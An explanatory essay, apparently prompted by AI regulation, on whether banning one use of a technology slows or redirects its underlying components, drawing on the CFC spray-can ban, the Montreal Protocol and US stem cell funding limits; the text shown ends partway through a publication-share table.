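# Whether banning an AI application slows or redirects the technology behind it

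## How banning a use could affect the technology behind it

An application ban forbids one use of a technology and leaves its other uses lawful. For example, a United Nations protocol of October 1995, in force since July 1998, forbids laser weapons designed to blind people. Surgeons, surveyors, telephone companies and armies may still use and improve lasers for other purposes. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that military interest in blinding weapons appears low, although weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment have appeared and may partly get round the rule.

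The protocol on blinding laser weapons probably had very little effect on laser research, because sales of those weapons were never likely to fund more than a small share of it. A ban could have a much larger effect on a technology that relied on the banned use for income, data or recruits. It might slow that technology, shift the work to other uses or countries, or change little. Which of these happens matters most when the worry behind a ban extends beyond the banned use. Banning one alarming product probably will not delay later, worse ones if research on what they have in common continues at the same pace, though the legislature may believe it will.

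The component technology is the knowledge, tools or materials that a banned use shares with permitted uses. For blinding weapons, it includes light sources and optics. An application ban differs from a capability restriction, which limits what a system may be able to do, regardless of how anyone uses it. Sandberg gives an example without using the term: the content industry, fearing piracy, had digital audio tape machines restricted so that consumers could not record high-fidelity sound. The limit applied to amateur musicians as well as pirates. An input restriction is a rule on what development needs, such as money, materials, data or computing power. Nuclear non-proliferation relies heavily on such rules, since the general scientific secrets leaked but governments could still restrict access to raw materials, processes and key components. Capability and input restrictions can act on component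 technology directly, while an application ban affects it only through side effects on what people can earn, learn or respectably work on.

### Why the order of inventions matters

Differential development means delaying risky technologies relative to safer or protective ones, to change the order in which they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may still be good enough when small violations do little harm, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be terminal if the ban covers destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild. Policy can still affect the pace of different technologies and perhaps their sequence. Bostrom wanted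 vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes how research funders and regulators can exploit the fact that some technologies reduce the risks of others. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, as vaccines do. Substitutes deliver similar benefits at lower risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach. Both versions require that somebody can identify a technology's impacts and that somebody can alter its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible. But foresight can fail. Soviet military censors saw no reason to withhold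 Pyotr Ufimtsev's 1960s work on surfaces that do not reflect radar from publication, and Sandberg recounts how American engineers translated the book and used it for the stealth bomber.

Bostrom also gave the best-known reason to think that a ban can only delay a technology. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, funding decisions and prohibitions may bring some capabilities forward and push others back, but the neglected ones still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route easy. A ban on a use that leaves its components free to develop allows such advances to continue. The progress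 in components during the ban is usually called an overhang, and it lets the banned use advance quickly once the ban ends or somebody breaks it.

The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too hard to reach with any amount of effort, or no one might ever develop a feasible technology even though research continues elsewhere. Sandberg adds an argument in the conjecture's favour, the unilateralist's curse. If a single actor can introduce a technology, and actors judge its merits independently and with some error, then the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead approaches certainty as their number grows. Sandberg also cites Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. The example supports the conjecture but also shows that it offers little guidance for policy, because the workshops of Babbage's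 day could probably have made the parts, and the delay of more than a century and a half had little to do with feasibility. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not imply using it, so a permanent ban on a use is compatible with the conjecture.

Differential development requires only a change in the order in which technologies arrive, which is compatible with the conjecture. The harder problem is that a dangerous use and the defence against it often rely on the same components. A ban that slows those components delays both and may not change their order. If the components keep advancing at full speed, work on the defence can continue, but the overhang can also grow. A ban serves differential development best when it delays steps that only the dangerous use requires, and whether it does so depends on the channels through which it acts.

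### Channels that slow the components

The most obvious way a ban could affect research is through lost revenue. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model, which goes back to the economist William Nordhaus, of how a firm decides what to spend on research. More spending raises the chance of success, but each extra dollar raises it by less than the one before, so the firm spends until another dollar would add only a dollar of expected profit. A ban that closes part of the future market lowers the profit from success, so the firm spends less. Current sales matter too, because a firm's own earnings are usually a cheaper source of research money than outside investors. A ban on a product already on the market can therefore leave less money for projects unrelated to the banned use.

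A ban could also affect a technology by depriving its developers of data and experience. When firms develop products using data, work for one customer can improve products for another, a gain known as a spillover. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measured a spillover among Chinese face recognition firms whose police contracts gave them access to surveillance video. The paper compared firms with contracts in places with many high-resolution cameras to firms with contracts in places with few. The firms that received more data went on to release about two more commercial software products over three years than the others. They also produced more software for storing and transmitting data, a sign that they had learned to handle large datasets.

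A ban on the police use would presumably take away much of that gain. The size of the loss is less clear, because the study covers firms that gained data, and a firm that has already trained its algorithms can keep them. A ban would also have an offsetting effect, because it would free engineers on government contracts to work on commercial products. In the Chinese case, the benefit of the data outweighed the loss of those engineers' time, but it might not in a field where data are plentiful from other sources.

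The stigma of a banned use can spread to permitted uses of the same technology. According to *The worsening divergence of biotechnology*, once a society has judged an innovation too risky, that judgement is hard to reverse even as evidence of safety accumulates, and consumer scepticism can discourage investment. The paper's example is engineered crops in the European Union. There is evidence from accidents that suspicion spreads between similar technologies. *Consumers' risk perception, market demand, and firm innovation*, a study of Chinese firms, reports that after a sudden accident the change in perceived risk affected innovation more at firms whose technology resembled that of the firm involved. It is harder to tell whether bans have a similar effect, because public alarm often causes the ban and would have done some of the damage without it. Sandberg gives a reason to expect that they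 do. Researchers mostly work in the open, in institutions that want to obey the law and depend on funding and prestige, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty, so both may avoid more than the law forbids.

### Channels that redirect the work

The effect of a ban on the technology's components depends partly on where the displaced scientists go. If they move to permitted uses of the same components, development of those components may not slow and could even speed up, but it will slow if they leave for an unrelated field. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the United States National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction, and found that even a shift to marginally different topics requires a substantial amount. This suggests that most scientists displaced by a ban will stay as close as they can to what they already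 know, which usually means close to the components. However, Myers studied offers of funding, which scientists can decline, and they can't decline a ban. The finding is therefore better evidence about where scientists would go than about how many would move.

Banned work can relocate to another country, institution or funding stream. When the United States barred federal money from most research on embryonic stem cells, private funders carried on, and several states put up money to keep the work from going overseas. Relocation can be costly, and the research may lose time while laboratories and funders reorganize, but who pays for the work makes little difference to what the world learns. Bostrom raised the same difficulty for dangerous technologies in a 2002 paper. If most countries forbid a destructive machine but a less scrupulous country develops it anyway, the ban may not have made anyone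 safer.

A ban also creates demand for substitutes. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, shows that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting substances, increased science and innovation on alternatives to them. The effect on the components depends on the kind of substitute. A substitute that performs the old task with the same basic knowledge brings new funding to that knowledge, while one from a different branch of science draws funding away. In both cases the ban leads to research that would otherwise have come later or not at all, so total research effort could rise.

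### How large the effect could be

Lost revenue is the easiest of these channels to put into numbers. The following formula is an illustration and comes from no study:

fall in research spending ≈ e × s × (1 − r)

Here s is the banned use's share of the technology's revenue, and r is the fraction of that revenue replaced by sales for other uses or in other places. The technology therefore loses a share s × (1 − r) of its revenue. The last term, e, is the percentage by which research falls when the market shrinks by one percent.

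If e = 1, research changes in proportion to the market. If the banned use brings in 5% of revenue and other buyers replace half of that, research falls by 1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Ordinary changes in research budgets could easily hide a drop of that size. If the banned use brings in 60% of revenue and other buyers replace only a fifth of that, research falls by 1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, which everyone in the field would notice.

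The best evidence on e comes from medicines. A correlation between drug sales and invention proves little, because good drugs create their own markets. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) therefore uses the ageing of the American baby boom, which shrank the markets for drugs that young people take and enlarged those for drugs that middle-aged people take, for reasons unrelated to laboratory science. A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market went with 4 to 6% more drugs with new active ingredients. Actual sales rose by about 4% when potential market size rose by 1%, so the response to actual sales is roughly proportional, with e between 1 and 1.5.

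*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) later used worldwide sales and found a lower e of 0.23, which implies about $2.5 billion of extra revenue for each additional new drug. Profit margins are higher in the United States than elsewhere, and Filson and colleagues calculate that if only American revenue influenced research, the same result would imply an e of 0.58. In their review, they settle on a long-run range of 0.25 to 1.5. With that range, the formula gives a fall of 0.6% to 3.8% in the first example and 12% to 72% in the second. The estimates of e vary by a factor of six, but lost revenue differs between the two examples by a factor of nineteen. A government trying to predict how a ban will affect a technology would therefore learn more from finding out who pays for the technology than from a better estimate of e.

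Using a single value of e is a simplification. Filson and colleagues describe a simulation by Abbott and Vernon in which American price cuts of 10 to 25% imply an e of about 0.6 and cuts of 40 to 50% imply about 1.4, because profits can disappear well before revenue does. A ban differs somewhat from a price cut, because the firm also saves the cost of making the goods it can't sell. Even so, research can stop altogether while some market remains. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, this happens once the profit from a dollar of research no longer covers the interest on it. When Filson simulated the end of price controls in every country, the number of research programmes almost tripled at first and then settled about 50% above its old level, as firms foresaw the competition they were creating. If losses follow the same pattern, a ban would have a larger effect in its first years than in the long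 run.

Many bans also cover uses that nobody sells yet. Their current share of revenue is zero, so the formula gives the wrong answer unless s stands for the share that investors expected. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that expectations matter, with drug research responding to foreseeable changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead. Much research also never depended on sales. Dubois and colleagues cite figures showing that the National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research in 2004, compared with about $40 billion by members of the main American drug industry association. A ban on a commercial use could leave public spending untouched, or a political decision could end that spending suddenly.

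### What counts as evidence

Suppose patents in some field fall from 100 a year to 90 after a ban. The cause might be the ban, a recession or a scientific dead end. Filson and colleagues reject industry-wide time series as a way of estimating e because, without a comparison group, researchers can't distinguish an effect from a coincidence in timing. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. If patents in a comparable field without a ban rose from 100 to 120 a year over the same period, the estimated effect is a loss of 30 patents a year, three times the before-and-after drop.

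The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Beraja and colleagues found no difference in software output between their two sets of firms before the data-rich contracts arrived. In the 2021 working paper on the Montreal Protocol, Dugoua compared molecules that could replace the banned chemicals with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to the ozone layer.

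Bans pose a special problem for such comparisons because scientists who leave the banned field can move into the comparison field. Suppose 10 of the 120 patents in the comparable field came from scientists who moved there because of the ban. Without them the field would have produced 110, so the true loss is 20. The method overstates the loss by 10 because it counts the movers' patents twice, once as missing from the banned field and again as part of the comparison field's output. Stigma causes the opposite error if it also reduces work in the comparison field. A closely related technology is the most natural comparison, but it is also the most likely to receive the displaced scientists and share the stigma.

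Good evidence therefore needs separate measures of the banned use, the components and where the work takes place. Recreational drugs show why. By Sandberg's account, decades of prohibition left production and use widespread while scientific research on the drugs fell drastically, and research on psychedelics is only now recovering. Meanwhile, illicit chemists developed a new way to make fentanyl and a stream of designer drugs that fall outside the wording of the law. A researcher could conclude that the ban had stopped the field or that it had done nothing, depending on whether they counted only journal articles or only users.

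## The 1978 ban on CFC spray cans and the later phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that are cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. They came into commercial use in the 1930s as refrigerator coolants, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, to blow the bubbles in plastic foam, to clean electronic parts and to propel the contents of spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and the freed chlorine destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* gives their first estimate as an ozone loss of 7 to 13% in 15 years. The estimate rested almost entirely on laboratory work and computer projections, and nobody reported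 an actual loss until 1985.

In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans but left other uses of CFCs alone, which is an application ban. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 capped the production and consumption of CFCs for any purpose, which is an input restriction on every industry that relied on them. Many of the same companies faced both rules within a decade, so the two can be compared unusually closely.

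### The spray-can ban and the growth of other uses

In the mid-1970s spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption, according to *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), a rule issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In March 1978 EPA and two other federal agencies banned CFC propellants in all but "essential" products. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists the steps by which the ban took effect. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays in October 1978, manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them in December, and interstate shipment of existing stock had to end in April 1979. The ban applied only to propellants, so sprays could still contain CFCs as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*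 (1993).

Replacing the propellant was easy. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* names hydrocarbons and compressed gases as the replacements, and some products, such as pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, used no propellant. Dugoua describes the switch as costless and as needing no significant research. The switch also began before the law required it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount that the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC propellants, and other large brands followed. The change came so fast that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had no time to bring a less harmful chemical of its own to market and lost those customers to products outside its field.

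The EPA estimated that the ban cut CFC use in American spray cans by about 95% and total American consumption by nearly half. But use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing, and by 1985 total American consumption was above its level before 1974.

Two tables published by the secretariat of the United Nations climate convention, UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), show where the growth came from. They cover the two most widely used CFCs, and their figures are international, so they include countries that never banned CFC sprays. Added together and rounded to thousands of tonnes, sales were:

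| Use | 1976 | 1982 | 1986 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray-can propellant | 432 | 208 | 224 | 8 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 180 | 224 | 48 |
| Foams | 112 | 177 | 253 | 11 |
| All other uses | 52 | 34 | 47 | 4 |
| Total | 751 | 599 | 749 | 71 |

Between 1976 and 1986, propellant sales fell by 208,000 tonnes, while sales for foams rose by 141,000 tonnes and for refrigeration by 69,000, so the total was almost unchanged. Solvents barely appear in these figures because the electronics industry mostly used a different compound, CFC-113. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) records that home-market sales of CFC-113 and the related CFC-114 for solvents and other minor uses rose from 5,783 tonnes in 1976 to 15,922 in 1984.

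European solvent sales nearly tripled without a comparable ban on sprays, which suggests that demand for CFCs in other uses was rising anyway. The American ban may have added to that demand by making CFCs cheap. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it left American producers with too much capacity, and that the inflation-adjusted price did not rise for more than a decade. No study appears to have separated the two effects, so the evidence does not establish that the ban pushed CFCs from spray cans into refrigerators. Assuming other uses would have grown just as much anyway, total sales in 1986 would have been about 28% higher if propellant sales had not fallen. The fall therefore reduced emissions, although growth in other uses hid the reduction.

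The ban caused only part of the fall in propellant sales. About 60% of the decline between 1976 and 1986 had happened by the end of 1978, and the first prohibition took effect only that October. Some companies were presumably preparing for a rule that the agencies had already proposed, while others were responding to their customers.

### Why producers stopped looking for substitutes and started again

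The remaining uses were harder to convert. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) examined about 100 ways of cutting emissions from products other than sprays and found nine that seemed workable without serious economic effects. A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates at the right temperature, and the best candidates were close relatives of CFCs. In hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), hydrogen replaces some of the chlorine, so they do less damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Chemists had known of many of these molecules for decades, but knew much less about how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or how they would behave in existing equipment.

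DuPont started looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending at about $70 million over the second half of the decade. In September 1986, DuPont said that it had identified several environmentally acceptable compounds that suited some existing uses, and that it had published these findings in 1980. One of them, now called HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. It could have replaced CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners if manufacturers had redesigned the equipment.

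DuPont and the other producers nevertheless ended their programmes around 1981. The main reason they gave was that they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal. In a 1986 statement, DuPont blamed both the market and regulatory policy for failing to provide "the needed incentives". The scientific case had also weakened. National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4%, down from earlier estimates of 10 to 15%. The new Reagan administration was also hostile to further regulation.

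The explanation leaves out DuPont's own role in holding off regulation. When EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its rules beyond spray cans, DuPont helped organize a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the lobbying was decisive, because public interest had faded once the spray cans were gone. If they are right, the ban may have reduced the pressure for research on the other uses by removing the product people associated with the problem.

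The search for CFC substitutes resumed in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried. Steed also thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September DuPont announced its support for an international limit and said that, with the right incentives, substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years.

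DuPont also had a commercial motive. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while the company expected substitutes, which few firms could make, to sell for five to ten times the price. Buyers could afford this because the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would switch only if governments restricted the cheaper product. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough. DuPont later said it decided in March 1988 to stop making CFCs solely because of the science. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical and argue that the company had made its commercial choice in 1986.

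Falkner reports that DuPont committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest effort of any producer. Part of this money came from its CFC profits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that these profits were 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986, and that DuPont had promised to spend most of them on research into alternatives. Thirteen companies from around the world founded two joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes, and Atochem and Allied-Signal set up a shared research programme. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the auditors of the United States Congress, concluded that impending regulation had led producers to speed up their work on substitutes.

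DuPont's earlier search was larger than it appears from these figures. The company spent $70 million over five years, or $14 million a year, and American consumer prices nearly doubled between the late 1970s and 1988. Adjusted for inflation, DuPont was spending almost as much each year in the 1970s as in 1988. However, this comparison depends on a single reported figure, the $70 million.

### Dugoua's study of the Montreal Protocol

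Twenty-three countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve them by 1998. Later meetings agreed on a full phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline to 1996 for most uses in industrial countries. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a company could not easily avoid the limits by moving production to one of them.

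Dugoua's study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, is the first to estimate how the treaty affected research. It follows 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve come from an industry assessment of December 1988 and two from histories of the negotiations. Dugoua searched the abstracts and summaries of 2.6 million American patents and the full text of 1.8 million scientific articles for every English name of each molecule, including 39 other names for HCFC-22. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mention at least one substitute. Few date from before 1987, and the counts then rise steeply.

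The comparison molecules were hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which American law lists because they harm health. They had similar uses but no link to ozone. Dugoua excluded three that companies had proposed as replacements for CFCs and those that appeared in far more documents than the substitutes did, then kept the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. The comparison stops in 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles because new American rules on the pollutants could have affected later research.

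Relative to this group, each substitute had about 21 additional patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% on its earlier average of 5.4. Each also had about 13 additional articles a year, an increase of 576%. The difference becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, which is plausible given how long a new project takes to produce a patent application or a paper.

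These percentages probably overstate the effect, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule and were counted more than once. Dugoua therefore repeated the analysis, treating all 14 substitutes as a single unit and counting each document once. This time the comparison was a synthetic control, a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. This analysis gives 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135% and 177%.

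The first method implies 294 extra patents a year across the 14 molecules, more than three times as many as the second. Double counting explains only part of the gap, because the 3,270 patents appear 5,999 times in the molecule-by-molecule data and correcting for this would lower 294 to about 160. The rest presumably comes from the choice of comparison chemicals. The treaty's effect on patents is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, although both methods show a large increase beginning at about the same time.

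The finding also holds when Dugoua gives more weight to frequently cited documents or to those that mention a molecule many times, and when the model allows for earlier patents leading to later ones. When Dugoua repeated the analysis as if the treaty had applied to each comparison chemical in turn, most showed no comparable rise. When Dugoua fitted the synthetic control only to the early years of data, it still tracked the substitutes closely until the treaty.

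Scientists who moved from the comparison chemicals to the substitutes could still distort the estimate. Dugoua found that 75% of the organizations with patents on substitutes had never patented anything on the main comparison chemicals. That makes large distortions less likely, though BASF, Dow and Allied worked on both. The study doesn't show where the extra researchers came from, so it can't establish whether chemical research as a whole increased or only changed direction.

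Dugoua also considered whether consumers, alarmed by the ozone hole, had driven the research. This seems unlikely, because patents rose about as fast for six substitutes with purely industrial uses that the public never sees, such as precision cleaning. Public funding probably wasn't the cause either. Dugoua knew of no grant programme for substitutes, although GAO lists nine EPA projects on recycling and CFC-free processes. These cost $441,100 in total, a tiny fraction of DuPont's budget.

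### Were the substitutes already available?

Patent records suggest that industry did not already have finished replacements for CFCs before the Montreal Protocol, contrary to a common account of why the treaty succeeded. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them before competitors could once the treaty created a market. Dugoua looked at patents month by month and found a gradual rise with no initial spike. Companies that had never patented a substitute before followed a similar path to those that had. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because producers had to test the chemicals in their customers' equipment.

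The evidence doesn't rule out a head start. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied applied for patents that other inventors later cited heavily, though most of the two companies' influential patents date from 1989 to 1991. The absence of a spike is also weak evidence against a head start in knowledge that nobody would patent, such as which compounds had failed a toxicity test in 1979. Maxwell and Briscoe count the chemicals identified by the early 1980s among the things that made the phase-out feasible, and DuPont's 1986 statement supports their view.

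The disagreement is partly about what counts as an available substitute. Producers knew which molecules to try but could not yet sell most of them. In 1988 DuPont told reporters that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. A year later the company announced that commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading refrigerant candidate, would begin by the end of 1990, well before the 1993 date observers had expected. The earlier research probably shortened the work, but the treaty gave producers a reason to finish it.

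Much of the new research focused on chemicals similar to CFCs, because producers wanted substitutes that would work in existing equipment and make use of their expertise. But two groups of these substitutes also caused harm. HCFCs still damage ozone, HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and both later had to be restricted. Electronics companies instead replaced CFC-113 with water-based cleaning or with manufacturing methods that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC market.

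### Whether the type of rule made the difference

Dugoua reports that patents and articles on the 14 substitutes stayed low after the spray-can ban and rose only after the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs themselves. This is good evidence that the ban did not set off a wave of invention in the uses it left alone. It doesn't show that the ban failed to move research at all, because the 14 molecules were candidates for foams, refrigeration and solvents, and the counts would miss any research on new propellants or pumps. No study appears to have measured the ban's effect on spray-can research. The patent data also begin in 1976, two years after Molina and Rowland's paper, so there is almost no baseline from before the controversy.

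DuPont's spending fits the inference less well than the patents do. The company paid for a substantial search for CFC substitutes in the 1970s, when a wider ban seemed possible, and dropped it when that became less likely, even though the spray-can ban was still in force. It resumed the search in 1986, before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. In both periods, DuPont seems to have responded to the rules it expected for uses that had no cheap alternative. Dugoua's theory similarly attributes the Montreal Protocol's effect to a credible signal that CFCs would become increasingly costly to use.

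Apart from the type of rule, several differences between the two measures could have made the later one a stronger signal to develop substitutes. Canada, Switzerland and Scandinavia took measures similar to the American ban, but the large European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market. A company that developed an expensive substitute in 1980 would have had to compete with cheap CFCs almost everywhere. After the Montreal Protocol, its main rivals faced the same limits. The treaty also set dates years in advance, while EPA's 1980 proposal for the remaining uses was never adopted.

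The science also changed. In 1978 regulators were acting on a hypothesis, and estimates of the damage soon fell. Within six months of the signing of the Montreal Protocol, an international panel had linked CFCs to the Antarctic hole and reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Dugoua's comparison chemicals can't remove the effect of these discoveries, because the discoveries affected only the ozone-depleting substances and their replacements. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the original treaty from the effects of its later amendments or the 1990 US tax on CFCs. The estimate is best read as the combined effect of all these measures, with some contribution from the new science.

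A later rule on car air conditioning suggests that restricting one use of a chemical can redirect research. The European Union decided to phase out HFC-134a in new car models from 2011 because of its effect on the climate, but left many of its other uses legal. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told a committee of the United States Congress that DuPont had identified alternatives with about 3% of the warming effect, and that the leading candidates would meet the European requirement. The company also planned to use the new chemicals in other kinds of refrigeration and in foams. This is one company's account, and DuPont also had reason to expect wider climate rules. But car makers could not replace a refrigerant as easily as cosmetics companies had replaced a propellant, so a supplier could expect to sell them something new. The spray-can ban may have produced little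 research mainly because spray cans needed it less than any other use of CFCs.

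## Limits on United States funding for embryonic stem cell research, 2001 to 2009

From August 2001 to March 2009, the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells but did not ban any of that research. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for work that the federal government refused to support. The rule restricted an input to research rather than an application, but like an application ban, it singled out one controversial line of work and left related work unrestricted. Several teams have since measured where the research went.

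### What the rule allowed

Stem cells can copy themselves and turn into specialized cells. Adult stem cells produce only some cell types, but embryonic stem cells can become any of the more than 200 types in the body. The biologist James Thomson and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and other scientists immediately saw them as a research tool and a possible source of replacement tissue. Making a cell line destroys an embryo, but the cells keep dividing in the laboratory, so many laboratories can share the line for years without destroying more embryos.

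American funding policy distinguished between destroying embryos to make stem cell lines and studying lines that already existed. *International Stem Cell Collaboration* describes the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a 1995 budget clause, repeatedly renewed by Congress, that forbids federal spending on research that destroys embryos. Thomson therefore relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered to fund work on lines that others had made without federal money. It had not awarded any grants when George W. Bush became president and put the proposals on hold.

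Under a compromise that President Bush announced on 9 August 2001, federal grants could pay for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) reports that NIH approved 78 lines, of which only 21 proved suitable for research. Most of the older lines had little value for treating patients because they were contaminated by the mouse cells used to grow them. Scientists with federal grants had to use a physically separate laboratory to work with newer lines.

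The rule gave embryonic stem cell research its first federal grants, so the field was better off than with no federal money, but it received less support than NIH had offered in 2000 and scientists had come to expect. Of the roughly $550 million that federal agencies spent on all stem cell research in 2005, about $24 million went to this field. Furman, Murray and Stern estimate in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that private funding for the field was about as large. Most studies of the rule's effect compare the field with others that faced no such limit, so they come closer to measuring the loss relative to NIH's 2000 offer.

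### The early fall in American output

Furman and colleagues started with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had listed as seminal just before the rule. They counted the later papers that cited any of the 16, assuming that new work in the field would almost always cite at least one, and sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. For comparison, they did the same with 51 core papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off chosen genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but RNA interference caused no political dispute.

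Their difference-in-differences analysis compares American citations with foreign ones in both fields to account for any general decline in the American share of science. By this measure, American output after the rule was 35 to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Furman and colleagues used RNA interference as their main comparison because laboratories could easily switch to other stem cell research, on adult or animal cells, even though that might seem a closer match. When they compared embryonic research with this other stem cell work, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. If many American scientists had moved into other stem cell research, this second comparison should have shown a larger loss than the first. The smaller loss suggests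 either that the dispute also discouraged related work or that RNA interference is a poor guide to how the field would have grown.

Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, argue for the second explanation. Any competent molecular biology laboratory could start using RNA interference, whereas human embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive, and few people knew how to handle them. These difficulties might have slowed the field under any policy. They would affect the estimate only if they held back American groups more than foreign ones, which is possible because several of the pioneering laboratories were in Israel, Australia and Britain.

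The estimated shortfall also appeared surprisingly early. It was already 51% in 2001, although the rule came in August of that year and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. American scientists could not have lost federal grants for this work, because there had been none. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the presidential election of 2000. Expectations may have affected research before any rule did, as with DuPont's work on CFC substitutes. But papers from the first months of 2001 mostly came from projects that began before the election, so part of the fall may have had nothing to do with policy.

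Output at the 25 leading American research universities fell short by about 33% on average but recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions the average shortfall was about 46%, and output recovered only partly. Rich universities could replace federal money with donations, though this took time. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million from donors by 2006 and kept its work on embryonic cells apart from federally funded research. Collaboration with foreign scientists also helped. Papers they wrote with Americans fell short only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone had the largest shortfall.

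### Studies that found no lasting loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications instead of citations. They collected 79,939 articles on stem cells from 1980 to 2010, identified 1,847 that concerned human embryonic ones, and added 13,813 on RNA interference. They found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Their table of national shares, here for 1999 to 2010 (from 1998 for RNA interference), also shows what happened where governments restricted the research itself:

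| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constraining policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

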